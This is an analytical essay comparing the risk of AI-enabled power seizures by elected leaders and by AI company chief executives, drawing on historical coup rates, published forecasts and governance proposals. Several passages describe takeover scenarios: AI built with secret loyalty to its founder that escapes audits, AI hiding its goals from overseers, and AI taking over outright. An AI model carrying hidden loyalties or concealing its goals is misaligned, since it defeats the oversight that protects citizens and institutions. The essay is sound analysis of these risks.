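Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecoms billionaire, founded a party in 1998, became prime minister of Thailand in 2001 and won about three-quarters of the seats in 2005. Critics accused him of bullying the press and filling supposedly independent agencies with allies. The army removed him in 2006, so nobody knows whether he would have ended Thai democracy himself. Bidzina Ivanishvili, Georgia's richest man, founded the party that won the country's 2012 election. He was prime minister for only a year, but his opponents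 say he has run the country from behind the scenes ever since. Georgia is one of the seven countries counted above.

These men used company money and media to get into politics, but their power in office came from the state, so they count as elected incumbents. An AI company leader could follow the same path, using a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users instead of three television channels. Elon Musk couldn't become president, because he was born in South Africa and the US Constitution requires a natural-born citizen, but he could still pay for someone else's campaign.

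### Should the old rates guide us?

On past experience alone, incumbents are clearly the greater danger. They ended at least seven democracies between 2009 and 2025, while no company leader took over a democracy by force. When something hasn't happened in *n* trials, statisticians often treat 3/*n* as a ceiling on its rate, because a higher rate would have produced at least one case 95% of the time. Counting each of the 1,550 years of democracy as a trial puts the ceiling for corporate coups at about 0.2% a year, less than half the low estimate for incumbents. Starting the count in 1945 would lower the ceiling further.

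But a company leader without an army had no realistic way to take over a country, even if he wanted to. The count of zero therefore reflects his low chance of success and is very weak evidence about his willingness to try. Clive, Rhodes and Prigozhin are reasons to doubt that businessmen are naturally restrained. If AI can do soldiers' work, the main obstacle that kept the count at zero could disappear.

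AI should change the rate of takeovers by incumbents less, because these takeovers depend less on soldiers. A leader who follows Orbán's method needs a large majority, cooperative legislators and patience, and AI doesn't obviously make any of these harder to get. AI could also help him stay in power afterwards. But his opponents would have AI too and might use it to organise or to expose him, so the rate could conceivably fall.

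A wealthy democracy like the United States may also be much less likely to break down than the average democracy. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in *Modernization* (1997) that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Treisman (2021) estimated that the risk of breakdown in the United States was extremely low, far lower than in any democracy that had failed.

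Hungary was well above that income level when V-Dem reclassified it, and V-Dem has since sharply lowered its rating of the United States. By its measure, Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest point in more than a century. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall in liberal democracy since 2000 than the United States did that year. Five of them had military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, had a self-coup.

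Democracies that start to decline often break down. On V-Dem's list, 15 of 28 did, or 54%, but that figure is too high because countries that recover drop off the list. Nord and colleagues also describe eight recovering countries, of which five avoided a breakdown, and three broke down and then restored democracy. Including them gives 18 of 36, or half.

That number is very different from Treisman's, and which one fits better depends on whether the United States is more like other rich democracies or other declining ones. V-Dem found that American elections were still sound in 2025. The Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms suggests that they still are, so even odds seem much too pessimistic.

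One way to combine an old rate with the possibility that the world is changing is to average over both. If *p* is the chance that AI removes the need for soldiers, then

yearly risk = (1 − *p*) × old rate + *p* × new rate

The old rates come from history and are roughly 0.5% for incumbents in an average democracy and close to zero for company leaders. The new rates are guesses. Suppose they are 2% for incumbents and 3% for company leaders, so that companies would be the greater danger once AI had replaced soldiers. If *p* is 20%, the overall risk is still higher from incumbents, at 0.8% against 0.6%, but if *p* is 50%, it is higher from company leaders, at 1.5% against 1.25%. The two risks are equal when *p* is one in three.

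The historical record is a good reason to start by worrying more about incumbents. To disagree, someone would have to believe both that AI will probably replace soldiers and that companies will benefit more than presidents when it does. We can't learn from the past whether either is true. The past can be misleading even about timing, because using a rate of 0.5% a year means assuming that next year will be much like the last one. A change in who needs soldiers could concentrate most of the danger in a few years.

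## How likely do forecasters think each route is?

Historical rates come from a world in which taking over a country required soldiers, officials or voters. Any probability for a takeover with advanced AI is therefore a guess, and few people have published one. The most detailed attempt is *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter whose author posts on LessWrong as nonplus.

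The essay's main figure is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. It assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. To reach the figure, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, but about narrower questions. The ranges around the results are wide.

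### What the 23% includes

| Route | Share of the 23% | Whose risk it is |
|---|---|---|
| All routes involving a head of government | More than half, so over 11.5 points | Elected leaders and autocrats |
| An autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI (route A1) | One of the two largest routes | Autocrats |
| A democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company (route D2) | One of the two largest routes | Elected leaders and company leaders |
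| Company leader routes | About 8 points | Company leaders |

Heads of government are involved in more than half of the risk, and the company leader routes make up about a third. These figures don't necessarily mean that politicians are the greater danger, because neither of the two largest routes is limited to elected leaders.

In the first route, an autocrat who already controls his own country gets ahead of the democracies in AI and ends up controlling the future. That is a good reason to worry about who wins an international race, but it isn't evidence about people who won a competitive election. Someone could think this route very likely and still trust every elected president completely. The second route needs both an elected leader and a company, so it is evidence about both groups and can't help rank them.

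The 8% is also ambiguous. In the essay's summary, nonplus writes that "Routes involving an AI company leader only add up to about 8%". This could mean that routes involving a company leader and nobody else come to 8%, or that all routes involving a company leader come to just 8%, in which case the alliance is presumably included. The first reading fits better with nonplus's argument that a company's main obstacle is its own government, which can notice the company's growing power and stop it. A company leader whose partner runs the government doesn't face that obstacle.

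### Leaving out the autocrats and the alliance

If the 8% means company leaders acting alone, the remaining 15% has to cover the autocracy, the alliance, elected leaders acting alone, and anyone else, such as a group of generals.

The summary figures limit how much of this can come from elected leaders acting alone. If their risk is a single route, it can't be larger than either of the two largest routes, and the three together can't exceed 15%, so it can't exceed 5%. Company leaders acting alone would then be the greater danger, at 8%, contrary to the impression the headline gives.

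The risk from elected leaders could be higher than this if it were spread over several routes. It would match the companies' 8%, though, only if the two largest routes totaled no more than 7%. The smaller of those two would then be 3.5% at most, and since no other route could be larger, the remaining 16% would have to come from at least five more routes. This could happen if the risk is divided among many small routes of similar size. If there are only a handful of routes, the risk from company leaders acting alone is higher.

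The ranking of the two groups is less certain under the other meaning of the 8%. If the alliance accounted for 5 of the 8 percentage points, for example, company leaders acting alone would have only a 3% chance, while an elected leader acting alone could have up to 5% on a single route. The ranking may therefore depend on how the position of one adverb is interpreted.

The comparison also depends on which group is held responsible for an alliance. The next table uses invented figures consistent with nonplus's totals: 6% for the autocracy, 5% for the alliance, 4% for elected leaders acting alone and 8% for company leaders acting alone.

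| How to count the alliance | Elected leaders | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 4% | 8% |
| Split it evenly | 6.5% | 10.5% |
| Count it all for the elected leader | 9% | 8% |
| Count it all for the company leader | 4% | 13% |

Elected leaders rank as the likelier group only if they get all or nearly all of the blame for alliances between an elected leader and a company leader. They arguably deserve most of it, because such an alliance turns a company's product into a tool of the state, and the elected partner betrays an oath and the voters. But the company leader supplies the AI that makes the plan possible, and if it secretly obeys him, he may also be left in charge.

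An alliance between a president and a company leader is one of the likeliest routes, even though it needs two willing people where the others need one, because each partner has what the other lacks. A company leader's main obstacle is the government, and a president's is that he doesn't have exclusive access to the best AI. A president can also approach several companies and needs only one to agree. The company leader doesn't have to want a dictatorship. He could agree to a series of profitable contracts, each with a respectable purpose, and realize only later that he had helped create a dictatorship.

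### A chief executive as dictator

The AI Futures Project published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* in October 2025. The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator ranged from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. The team thought the chance would be higher if it included small groups seizing power together.

The 2% and 20% estimates came from different people on one small team, so the range reflects their disagreement rather than a margin of error around an agreed figure. Team members that far apart would probably recommend quite different policies.

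The project's scenario makes four assumptions:

- Developers solve alignment in time, so that the most advanced AI systems have the goals their developers intend.
- Checking what goals an AI system has remains hard, or institutions fail to do the checks, so that nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The chief executive of a major AI company is hungry for power and acts when he gets the chance.

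The scenario makes these assumptions, but the 2% to 20% estimate isn't conditional on them. It already accounts for the chance that some of them are false, which is presumably one reason it isn't higher. Multiplying it by the chance that a chief executive is power-hungry would count that chance twice. Because of the fourth assumption, the scenario can't be evidence of what real chief executives want. The project leaves readers to decide how dubious that assumption is.

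The project admits that the first two assumptions fit together awkwardly. If nobody can tell what goals an AI system has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure of giving it the right ones. The project says that holding both assumptions is fairly common among people in AI, particularly at the leading companies, though safety researchers tend to be more pessimistic about solving alignment.

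The second assumption matters much more for a company leader than for a president. A president might even welcome good tests of an AI's loyalties, because he could use them to confirm that the military's AI obeyed him.

A forecaster who assumes that alignment works knows the AI will be loyal, but the plotter doesn't. The AI Futures Project, like Filan, thinks a chief executive might hold back because his own AI could betray him. Forecasters should therefore ask how many people would try to seize power without being sure that their AI was loyal. Otherwise they will overestimate the company leader's willingness. They will also overestimate a president's, but by less, because more of his plan relies on people and institutions he already understands.

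The AI Futures Project mentions that the person who takes over could instead be the head of state in the United States or China, but it published no comparable range for a president. Without one, the range it did publish doesn't show which of the two it considers likelier.

### Three different questions

In an August 2025 interview with AXRP, Tom Davidson gave a rougher estimate of about 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. He started from the view that mature democracies had proved robust against military coups but had recently looked much less robust against executive ones. He thought AI would first make executive coups "a fair bit more plausible". These comments suggest more concern about presidents than the 10% alone shows, because that figure also covers coups by company leaders.

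| Forecast | What would have to happen | Where | Who could do it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nonplus, November 2026 | Fewer than 25 people control humanity's future | The world | Anyone | About 23% |
| AI Futures Project, October 2025 | A chief executive uses AI to become dictator | The world | A company leader | 2% to 20% |
| Davidson, August 2025 | An AI-enabled coup | The United States | Anyone | About 10% |

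A single event could count in one row but not in another. If an American president used a robot army to cancel elections while China kept an equally powerful AI, that would be a coup in Davidson's sense. But it might never become the outcome nonplus has in mind, because two large states would still be competing for control of the future.

The reverse is possible too. In one ending of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, the government partly nationalises AI and a committee ends up in control, with the company's chief executive as one of several members. This outcome would fit nonplus's description if the committee had fewer than 25 members. But the chief executive wouldn't be a dictator, and if Congress had set up the committee lawfully, the outcome might not be a power seizure.

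"No AI takeover" is also a looser condition than nonplus's, because it includes futures where nobody builds superintelligence and ones where governments force the industry to slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks a chief executive is less likely to take over if solving alignment requires a government-coordinated slowdown, because officials would be watching what happened inside the companies.

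Suppose that half of the futures without an AI takeover meet nonplus's two assumptions, and that all the danger from chief executives lies in that half. The project's 2% to 20% would then become 4% to 40% on nonplus's terms, and adding small groups would raise it further. Nonplus's 8% for company leaders is well within the project's published range, but it would be near the bottom of the adjusted one. Much of the AI Futures team may therefore be more worried about company leaders than nonplus is.

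To remove the conditions from nonplus's 23%, readers have to multiply it by their own probabilities that superintelligence arrives this century and that it is aligned if it does. Probabilities of 80% and 50% give about 9%, which happens to be close to Davidson's 10%, while 40% and 30% give under 3%. Readers would then add whatever risk they see in the futures nonplus sets aside, such as a coup that uses AI well short of superintelligence.

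Timing causes a similar problem. Under nonplus's assumptions, superintelligence could arrive in 2028 or 2095, so the 23% isn't an annual rate and can't be compared with a historical risk of 0.5% to 1% a year. In the interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI research speeds up enough to produce extremely rapid advances, at perhaps 50% within five years. This is a forecast about technology, and a coup would still need someone to plot it, an opportunity, and a failure by everyone else to stop it. But if someone expected a 10% risk overall, and thought all of it depended on an explosion with a 50% chance of happening, they would expect a 20% risk once the explosion had begun.

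### Guesses made from smaller guesses

Breaking a forecast into steps has the advantage of making it easier to criticise, but doesn't necessarily make it precise. Suppose a company leader has to get through four steps. A forecaster who gives each step a 50% chance gets an overall probability of about 6%. A slightly more sceptical forecaster who gives each step 35% gets 1.5%, and a slightly more worried one who gives each 65% gets 18%. The last two disagree only moderately about any single step, but their answers differ by a factor of twelve, which is about the size of the disagreement inside the AI Futures team.

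Listing routes separately can also raise the total estimate, because spelling out each possibility makes it easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked students how likely it was that a death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. An essay that works through many routes to extreme power could have the same effect on its author, and a group would look more dangerous if the author divided its routes more finely.

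The three forecasts are not independent either. Davidson works at Forethought, which published nonplus's essay in its newsletter. The AI Futures Project drew heavily on Forethought's report about coups and thanked its three authors for feedback. If that report omits something important about how states defend themselves, all three forecasts could share the mistake. Their agreement should therefore count for less than if the forecasts had been made independently.

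People in this circle also tend to accept premises that outsiders doubt. In the interview on AI and democracy, Davidson said that many people who work closely on AI almost take it for granted that an intelligence explosion is coming, while people elsewhere often have little idea that experts expect one. The insiders may be right, since they see the technology first. But people who think a danger is likely are also more likely to spend years studying it and publish an estimate of its probability.

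Forecasts about AI risk can depend a lot on who makes them. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record at predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of discussion brought the two groups little closer. Superforecasters might well give lower figures for AI-enabled takeovers too, though that is a different question. It is harder to guess whether they would rank presidents and company leaders differently from specialists, because general scepticism about AI should lower both estimates.

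### Whether the government would step in

The lower figure nonplus gives for company leaders depends largely on the judgement that a government will notice a company becoming too powerful and stop it. The AI Futures Project partly agrees. It thinks an "appropriately concerned" government should be able to keep chief executives and other insiders from making AI loyal to themselves, and that this would be considerably easier than preventing misaligned AI. But it wants governments to have early information about what happens inside the companies, and tamper-proof oversight of everyone who works there by the time AI can conceal its goals and pass them to its successors. A government that started worrying a year too late might be able to stop a company but not know that it needed to.

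Cotra gives no probability for a company takeover, but she argues that a state could come to depend on the leading company, which is a direct reason to doubt this judgement.

A moderate change in the estimated chance that the government would stop a company leader is enough to reorder nonplus's groups. Suppose the 8% came from a 40% chance that some company leader gets far enough to need stopping and an 80% chance that the government then stops him. Lowering the 80% to 60% doubles the company figure to 16%. If the 8% means company leaders acting alone, 16% is more than the 15% left for autocrats, alliances, elected leaders acting alone and everyone else combined.

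The government might also step in much earlier by taking charge of AI development itself, as one of Cotra's readers expects. This would transfer some of the risk from company leaders to elected ones. For illustration, suppose that without a government-led project, company leaders have a 12% chance of taking over and elected leaders 4%, and that with one, the figures are 2% and 10%. If *g* is the chance of such a project, then

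company leaders' risk = 12% − 10% × *g*

elected leaders' risk = 4% + 6% × *g*

The two are equal, at 7%, when *g* is one half. Two people who agree completely about the character of presidents and chief executives could still rank them in opposite orders if only one of them expects the government to take over AI development. The total risk in this example also falls with a project, from 16% to 12%, but only because of the numbers chosen. A badly designed project could easily raise the total. It could also make an alliance more likely, since the government would still need the company's leaders and researchers until AI could do their jobs.

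## What do people who rank the two differently disagree about?

Putting the government in charge of building advanced AI would reduce the danger from company leaders but increase the danger from elected ones. Proposals about who should build the technology therefore tend to rank the two dangers, even if only implicitly. In *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's report on coups, writes that among people who worry about someone deliberately seizing power, some mostly fear the chief executive of an AI company and others mostly fear a head of state.

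Few of them argue mainly from character. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares do in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. They write that the executives of the top AI companies don't seem honest or rule-abiding enough to make deals with, though they think somewhat better of Demis Hassabis, who has kept his word in their experience. They want governments to take the decision to build superintelligence away from all of these executives.

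But most of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would still hold if AI companies had different executives. They write that if Sam Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and Microsoft might well replace him, and competitors would carry on. They mainly fear that AI itself will take over, so their distrust of Altman doesn't mean they think he is more likely than a president to attempt a coup.

### Four proposals for who should build it

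In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. His essay *IV. The Project*, from the series *Situational Awareness*, describes something closer to defence contracting than outright nationalisation. The leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge their efforts, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power.

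Aschenbrenner fears company leaders more. He thinks that if private companies built superintelligence, a single chief executive could plausibly overthrow the government, without needing employees' help because AI would have replaced most of them. Governments have courts, constitutions and generals who refuse illegal orders. He argues that these have withstood hundreds of years of testing, while the special governance structures of AI companies collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also points out that the US military could already seize power, and that nobody guards against this by giving private companies nuclear weapons.

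The best objection to Aschenbrenner's view starts from his own remark about employees. If AI can replace the engineers who might resist a chief executive, it can also replace the soldiers who might resist a president. He could reply that armies will automate much later than AI companies, but he expects superintelligence to force the United States to rebuild its military completely within years. The institutions he trusts would therefore have to survive a change they have never faced.

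People can also want a government project without fearing chief executives. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) attributes the growing calls for government involvement to the risk of Chinese spying and sabotage at private labs. In one such call, a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first organisation to build AGI ends up governing the world. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, that organisation might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from catching up. Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of organisation to do this, because its home government starts with much more force and can monitor the company and take it over.

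Forethought thinks a company leader is the least likely to end up ruling, but also the ruler it would least like to have, so it prefers a government-led project. A company's AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governance structure, which nobody designed to govern a society. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once he had AGI. Even if he did none of these, the company's largest shareholders would hold power.

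Forethought doesn't trust a single president either, so it suggests that a coalition of democracies run the project under a temporary agreement. If one member's government became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Forethought would leave out other countries partly because, in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by the military or a strong leader, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

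But a coalition would have less to fear from outsiders. Other countries could restrain a purely American project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until it shared its model. A coalition that controlled the whole chip supply chain could ignore such threats, so its members would have to restrain one another under untested rules. Forethought published the paper as work in progress and holds its conclusions weakly.

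In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively oppose merging Western AI development into a single project. They most fear the small group who would run such a project and have close ties to the government. Competing developers have the expertise and motive to expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best AI to keep up, which gives more people access to it. A single project would face neither pressure. A single president could also work much more closely with one project than with five. Rules could limit the project's power, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it was powerful enough.

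They think anyone who is very confident that centralising would be good is mistaken. They also doubt their own conclusion, because it might be impossible to protect several companies from spies, or regulators might fail to stop the companies from racing. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thought the risk was much higher could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for a slower, safer project.

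Davidson himself has raised a stronger objection, that competition does little to restrain a president. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that a president could get loyal AI from evenly matched companies if the government was becoming less democratic and the companies failed to coordinate a refusal. Having several competing projects therefore protects mainly against founders seizing power.

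The philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave development to private companies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in them, while the host government regulates the companies and promises not to seize them. He most wants to avoid a nationalised project run by the security services. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Franklin Roosevelt died. Aschenbrenner mentions Truman's ignorance too, but thinks the remedy is for the Senate to confirm the new project's key officials.

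Bostrom argues that private ownership would create "a kind of dual veto", because the company and the government would each have significant power. Property law is old and familiar, and influential shareholders would have their own money at stake if a president tried to confiscate the company. Bostrom also suggests technical protections that might stop the company's computers if a president seized it. Several countries could each hold a key for sending regular coded messages to the company's data centres, which would shut down if too few arrived.

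But owning shares is different from controlling a company. In Bostrom's example, founders can hold shares with 1,000 votes each, and the founders of Anthropic and SpaceX actually have special voting rights. Bostrom also concedes that regulation would be too slow if AI improved very quickly, so the company and the government might need to work unusually closely, perhaps with officials inside the company. That would weaken the dual veto when it was most needed.

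### What the ranking depends on

None of these proposals needs an opinion on whether founders are more ruthless than presidents. They depend on five other questions.

| Question | Elected leaders are the greater danger if | Company leaders are the greater danger if |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead could a company get before its government reacted? | Its lead stays small, or officials act early | It gains years' worth of progress before they act |
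| Can anyone detect a hidden loyalty? | Tests find it before the state adopts the AI | It survives every test |
| Does legal authority restrain a president or give him cover? | He can present each step as lawful | It exposes his plans to people who can stop them |
| Would courts, legislatures and armed forces hold? | They give way to him | They stop him but miss a plot inside a company |
| Would the two check each other or join forces? | They join forces and he can choose among companies | They join forces and he depends on one company |

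The size of the lead matters so much because, as Hadshar said in her interview, a company could build a robot army in secret only if AI research sped up enormously, while a president could get loyal military AI without that speedup. Someone who expects AI to improve fairly steadily should therefore worry more about the president, whatever they think of the people involved.

Those who do expect a sudden acceleration disagree about how quickly the government would respond. nonplus and *AGI and World Government* both expect the state to see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge, but late and clumsily. He notes that Einstein wrote to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, but that the full-scale American effort began only in December 1941. With the tenfold speed-up in Cotra's example, a two-year delay would give a company twenty years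 of ordinary progress.

In *Three Notes on ‘Situational Awareness’*, Leicht doubts that the government would respond decisively when it matters. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's project might never happen, but Aschenbrenner would have more reason to fear chief executives. Leicht also doubts that companies have enough commercial incentive to progress so quickly. If they don't, they are less likely to gain a long lead.

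A government could also limit the lead by law. Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading developer to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power. Two people who rank presidents and founders differently may simply disagree about whether a legislature will pass rules like these in time.

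People also disagree about whether hidden loyalties in AI would be detected. In 2025 Davidson thought they would be very hard to get away with, while the AI Futures Project's scenario about a chief executive assumes that his go undetected. Better tests for hidden loyalties would hinder founders but not a president who had openly ordered obedient AI. They would therefore make the president the more likely danger, without raising his own chances of taking power.

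Aschenbrenner sees a president's place in a legal chain of command as a restraint, while Davidson sees it as an advantage in an executive coup because, as he told AXRP, a head of state already has legitimacy. The Anthropic dispute gives Davidson some support, since several agencies dropped Claude within days because the order came from a president. It also gives Aschenbrenner some, since a judge suspended the order about a month later. A month is a short delay in a contract dispute but could be long enough to decide a coup.

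In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher avoids judging particular politicians by assuming that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and he wants institutions strong enough for democracy to survive that. This seems the right assumption for anyone writing rules that will outlast the current president. But it doesn't show that presidents are worse than founders, since one could equally assume that a would-be tyrant will one day run the leading AI company.

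On courts, legislatures and armies, people mostly disagree about whether the past record of these institutions still counts. Aschenbrenner relies on that record. According to the summary of Qureshi's interview with her, Hadshar says that today's checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not work at the speed of AI. Fisher thinks that automating the executive branch and the military without strengthening oversight could end political freedom for good.

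If these institutions failed, the president would benefit much more than a company leader, who would still face a president with soldiers. People who doubt that American institutions are strong therefore have a reason to rank presidents higher. Svolik's finding that old democracies are no safer from their own leaders than young ones supports those doubts, while the Democrats' victory in the 2026 midterms is some evidence against them.

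Hadshar suspects that a seizure of power might come only at the end of a long, confusing period, after some new organisation of people and AI had replaced the institutions we know. If so, both Aschenbrenner and his critics could be preparing for the wrong opponent.

Bostrom's dual veto works only if presidents and company leaders restrain each other. Rothkopf (2026), in *Trump Is Creating a Monster Class That Will Dictate Our Fate*, thinks they are already doing the opposite, with Donald Trump's favoured billionaires gaining power over the country's future in exchange for personal loyalty to him. Aschenbrenner's project would deliberately bring the two sides together, and government part-ownership of the companies might do the same. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*, reports that in June 2026 both the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and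 Trump were open to part-ownership, which Trump called a partnership.

A company leader's power to veto a president's takeover can weaken when there are more companies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a takeover needs a willing president and a willing company leader, and each person independently has a 10% chance of being willing. With one company, the chance that both are willing is 1%. With five, the chance that at least one company leader is willing is 41%, so the chance of a willing pair rises to about 4%. More companies make it harder for any one of them to dominate, but they also give a president more people to ask. Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several.

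If a president and an AI company leader joined forces, whoever needed the other less would be more likely to rule. A president who could replace one company with another would be in charge, but a company leader years ahead of his competitors could demand much more, and might secretly keep the AI loyal to himself.

### Safeguards that move the danger

Elected leaders and AI company founders can restrain each other, so weakening one group may help the other. Hadshar warned in the 80,000 Hours interview that some measures against a power seizure might only change who is most likely to carry one out.

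One of her examples is auditing AI models for secret loyalties. Audits make it harder for a company leader to take over a country through the AI he sells to its army. But a well-meaning company might have hidden a loyalty in its AI so that it could switch the AI off if a president used it to seize power. An audit that found this loyalty would remove a check on the president. However, the switch would be just as useful to a company leader planning his own coup, and the public couldn't tell which he intended. The Pentagon feared something very similar from Anthropic.

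Government oversight of AI companies could reduce the risk from founders while increasing the risk from presidents. Government inspectors inside a company might notice its chief executive giving himself private use of the best model, and stop him. But they would also learn what the model could do and gain influence over the people who run it, and a president could abuse both. Someone who fears founders more may think this risk worth taking, while someone who fears presidents more may prefer to have the inspectors report to a court or to Congress.

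Hadshar said people disagree about how to balance companies against the government if a country has to choose. She compared the problem to designing the US Constitution, where every new check raises the question of how to keep that check under control. She was more hopeful about measures that would restrain both groups. One is to train government AI to follow the law, which would make it harder for a president to give it illegal orders and for a company to build in loyalty to its founder. Another is to give legislators, judges and investigative journalists access to the best AI, so that the executive branch isn't the only part of government with access. Even these measures could help the wrong people, since a tool that helps citizens organise against a coup might also help the plotters.

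Hadshar and her Forethought colleague William MacAskill favour an arrangement modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that ran the first global satellite network. An international body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several competing companies. The body could restrain a founder, its member countries could restrain a president, and the companies could watch one another. Hadshar acknowledged that this would fail if a massive intelligence explosion put one company far ahead. She also worried about international projects in general, because they require people to design a powerful new institution from scratch and get it right.

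### Who has the right to decide, and whose rule would be worse

People could agree on all these predictions and still disagree about who should control advanced AI. Someone might think a president is more likely than any founder to seize power, and still believe that the president has a better right than a founder to direct the technology as long as he obeys the law. Palmer Luckey was arguing about that right when he defended the Pentagon, whereas Ben Thompson was arguing about what governments will tolerate.

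People can also take a side in much of the public debate about ownership without having any opinion on whether Altman is likelier than Trump to attempt a coup. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that a weapon of mass destruction can't be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer responds to such demands in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), saying that every major technological revolution produces calls for political control.

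Bostrom disputes the assumption that a government project would be more representative. A nationalised American project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American. He compares such a project with global share ownership using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. Global share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. The comparison is less favourable to his proposal than it looks, because it measures only who owns the shares. If founders have extra votes, control could be much more unequal than ownership.

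An election gives a president the right to govern within the law, but not to stay in power by force. Elections are therefore a good reason to let elected governments regulate AI, but a poor reason to prefer a president's dictatorship to a founder's. Hadshar said that some people would definitely rather have the US government as dictator of the world, and others would definitely rather have Google. She thought the first group had in mind representation and the stronger checks on governments, and the second group had in mind Google's competence. But a president who had seized power would have removed most of those checks, so the case for the government would be much weaker.

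*AGI and World Government* suggests also comparing rulers by how many people they represent. Going from one person to a hundred million is an improvement of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. This is a strong argument against any dictatorship, but it doesn't help determine which dictator would be worse, because a president and a founder ruling alone would each represent one person.

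Elected leaders and company founders might differ in how long their rule would last. Hadshar noted that rivals helped to end both Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, the first by conquest and the second partly by outcompeting it. A president could take over his own country with AI no better than other countries had, which would leave foreign rivals in place. A company leader who overpowered the American state would probably need such a large lead in AI that no other country could resist him either. His rule might then cover more of the world and be much harder to end.

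Suppose a company leader were half as likely as a president to seize power, but his rule would be three times as bad. The expected harm from the company leader would be one and a half times as great, so someone trying to prevent the most harm should focus on him, even if they think the president is more likely to seize power.
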